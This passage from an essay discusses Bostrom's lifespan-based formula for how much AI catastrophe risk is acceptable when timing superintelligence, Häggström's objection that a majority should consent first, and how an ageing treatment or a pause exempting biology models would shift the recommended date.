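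The acceptable risk also varies around the average, depending on how long a person has left to live. For someone with a year to live, the formula gives an acceptable risk of 99.9%, or 95% if superintelligence added only 20 years. With the same 20 years added, the figure for a child with 70 years left would be only 22%. The people Cason had in mind, who cannot wait for a cure, would gain most from speed, but everyone would share the risk. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy.

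By the formula, even a deal that killed 97% of people would be worth taking if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Few people would accept that deal, although it raises the average lifespan.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the lack of consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he guesses that an ordinary person would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. His main point, which does not depend on this guess, is that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble on their behalf. He also complains that the paper he is criticizing limits itself to existing people in a way that lets its author disown the conclusions while others use them to argue for speed.

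Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing could come from specialised AI or ordinary medicine, and that this would make waiting much less harmful. If scientists were confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay superintelligence for 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live that long anyway. He suggests that such a treatment is more likely if AGI is decades away, but he does not estimate its probability, which could change his recommended date by decades. If a cap exempted specialised biology models, scientists could keep working towards the treatment throughout the pause.
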